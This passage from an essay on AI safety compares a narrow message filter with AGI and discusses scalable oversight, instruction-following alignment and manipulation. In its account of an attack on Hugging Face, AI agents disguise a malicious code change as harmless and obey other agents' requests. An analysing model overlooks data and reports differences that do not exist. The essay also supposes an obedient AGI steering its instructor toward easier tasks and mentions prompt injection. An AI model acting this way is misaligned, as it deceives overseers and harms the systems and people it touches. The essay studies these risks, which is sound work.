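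If a message filter makes mistakes, its builders can retrain or delete it, and it can't stop them.

### Work that people cannot check

Developers train and correct AI by judging what it does. Once its work is too hard or too extensive for them to judge, they can reward only what looks right. Christiano has proposed splitting a hard task into simpler pieces that a person or a trusted model can check. Spizzirri considers this a real advance, but objects that at each stage the system learns to satisfy the checker, which may be wrong.

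The people who investigated the July attack ran into this problem. The three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 very long records, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They checked what they could, and found that one of the analysing agents had overlooked a large amount of data and another had reported differences that didn't exist. The analysis also tended to take the viewpoint of the agents under investigation. When one of them disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, the model's account didn't make the deception clear.

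The same model had taken part in the attack, making up about 5 per cent of the agents. METR saw no sign that the model lied to the investigators, but isn't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

A defender can have this problem too, even if it only flags messages. Ruth can tell whether it was right about the diet advertisement, but she may be unable to tell whether it was right to hide a brilliant moral argument. A second AI that checked the first might share its mistakes. The needs of the two projects overlap here, although the problem arises for some of Ruth's messages and could arise for most of an AGI's work.

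### Why a narrow job helps

Spizzirri accepts fixed rules for limited, monitored tools, but thinks autonomous systems need values that can develop as they act. The builders of limited tools still face some hard questions about values. One of his examples, a content moderator, has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Getting that balance wrong does less harm when the system's job is narrow.

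Suppose Ruth gets 100 messages a day and her filter is right about 99 per cent of them. It makes about seven mistakes a week. Each one wrongly hides or shows a single message, and she can reverse many of them on Sunday. An AGI that took a million important actions a day with the same reliability would get 10,000 of them wrong.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* says that AI in high-stakes work should follow its specification to as many "nines" of reliability as the work requires, but that nobody yet knows how to ensure this. Commercial aviation took decades to reach about seven nines, or one fatal accident in roughly 16 million flights. At seven nines, the AGI in this example would still fail about once every ten days, and a single irreversible failure could be catastrophic.

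The filter keeps its advantage only while someone supervises it. Spizzirri warns that oversight can become a formality, as it would if Ruth stopped looking at her hidden messages. One person's filter also has little effect on the kinds of messages its rules were written for, but a filter with a hundred million users would change how advertisers write, and perhaps how friends do.

### A narrow job for a general model

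OpenAI's agents also had a narrow job. They were told which flaw they had to use and that any other method would fail. These limits were in the wording of the task, but the agents had powerful tools, a connection to systems they shared with other agents, and in some cases several days to work. For a general model to be safe, then, its builders have to both limit its permission to one kind of task and make it unable to do much else.

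This is a reason to worry about some defenders more than others. A filter that reads a message, returns a verdict and stops could not have attacked Hugging Face, whatever model it ran on. But a defender that checks an advertiser's claims needs access to the internet, and one that monitors Ruth's mail, chat and phone needs access to her accounts. Each kind of access makes a defender more useful to her but also gives it more ways to exceed its task.

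Even a filter that only flags messages is open to prompt injection if it is built on a language model, because it reads text written by strangers. The agents share this weakness. METR notes that they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

The incident is weak evidence of how often an ordinary defender would misbehave. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. The rest ran on a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its safeguards against hacking because hacking was the point of the test. The investigation also didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Defense One (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the instructions and software around its public chatbot can reduce the tendency to break into systems more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging if true, but nobody can calculate the remaining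 risk without the original rate.

Safeguards that keep attackers from misusing a general model can also block people who are defending themselves. According to Defense One, Hugging Face's engineers tried to use OpenAI's tools after the break-in to find out how the agents had got in, but the tools' safeguards blocked them. They used a Chinese model with freely available weights instead.

### An AGI that does as it is told

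Perhaps an AGI can be safe without a full theory of human values. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* proposes an AGI whose central goal is to do what its instructors mean and to check with them when that is unclear. Nobody would then have to specify human values precisely, and the instructors could correct the AGI's misunderstandings or order it to shut down. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, a later piece by the same author, is less optimistic that this would be easy, but considers it even more likely that developers will try it, since it is already their main target in practice.

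*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* defends a similar aim, which it calls "robust reasonable compliance". An AI should follow its specification exactly where it is clear. Where it is unclear, the AI should do what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable, and it shouldn't work out its own theory of what is best for humanity.

These proposals avoid many questions about what is good for people, but an obedient AGI could still influence the orders it receives. Suppose its goal is to succeed at whatever its instructor asks. She is about to ask for a cure for a disease, which it has a 20 per cent chance of finding. If it truthfully emphasises the difficulties, she may instead ask for a review of the research, which it has a 99 per cent chance of completing. Steering her towards the easier request would make it much more likely to succeed at what she asks.

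Developers could remove this motive without defining manipulation. They could score the AGI against the instruction she would have given without the conversation, just as path-specific training ignores benefits gained by changing a user's tastes. But they can't remove the AGI's influence on her, because it has to describe her options to check what she means, and she may choose differently depending on which ones it mentions and how much it says about the risks. So it needs some idea of the difference between informing her and steering her, which is a large part of the concept of manipulation.

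She could order the AGI not to manipulate her. Current language models may understand "manipulate" well enough to follow that order in most cases, and she could correct them in others. Her corrections would help less if the AGI had already changed what she considered manipulation, so its understanding has to be roughly right from the start.

An instruction-following AGI still needs the concept of manipulation, but it can probably manage with a cruder version than the defender can, because it can be overcautious about its own conduct. It could refuse to argue for or against any instruction, and ask her to get a second opinion from someone it hasn't spoken to. That would make it slower and less helpful, but still useful. Ruth's defender can't apply such a broad rule to other people's messages without blocking the essay and her friend's letter.

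Obedience also protects only the people who give the orders. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* acknowledges that somebody could write a specification for an AI that does as much harm as possible. The diet company would want something milder, such as an AGI that never manipulated the company but did its best to sell Ruth the plan.
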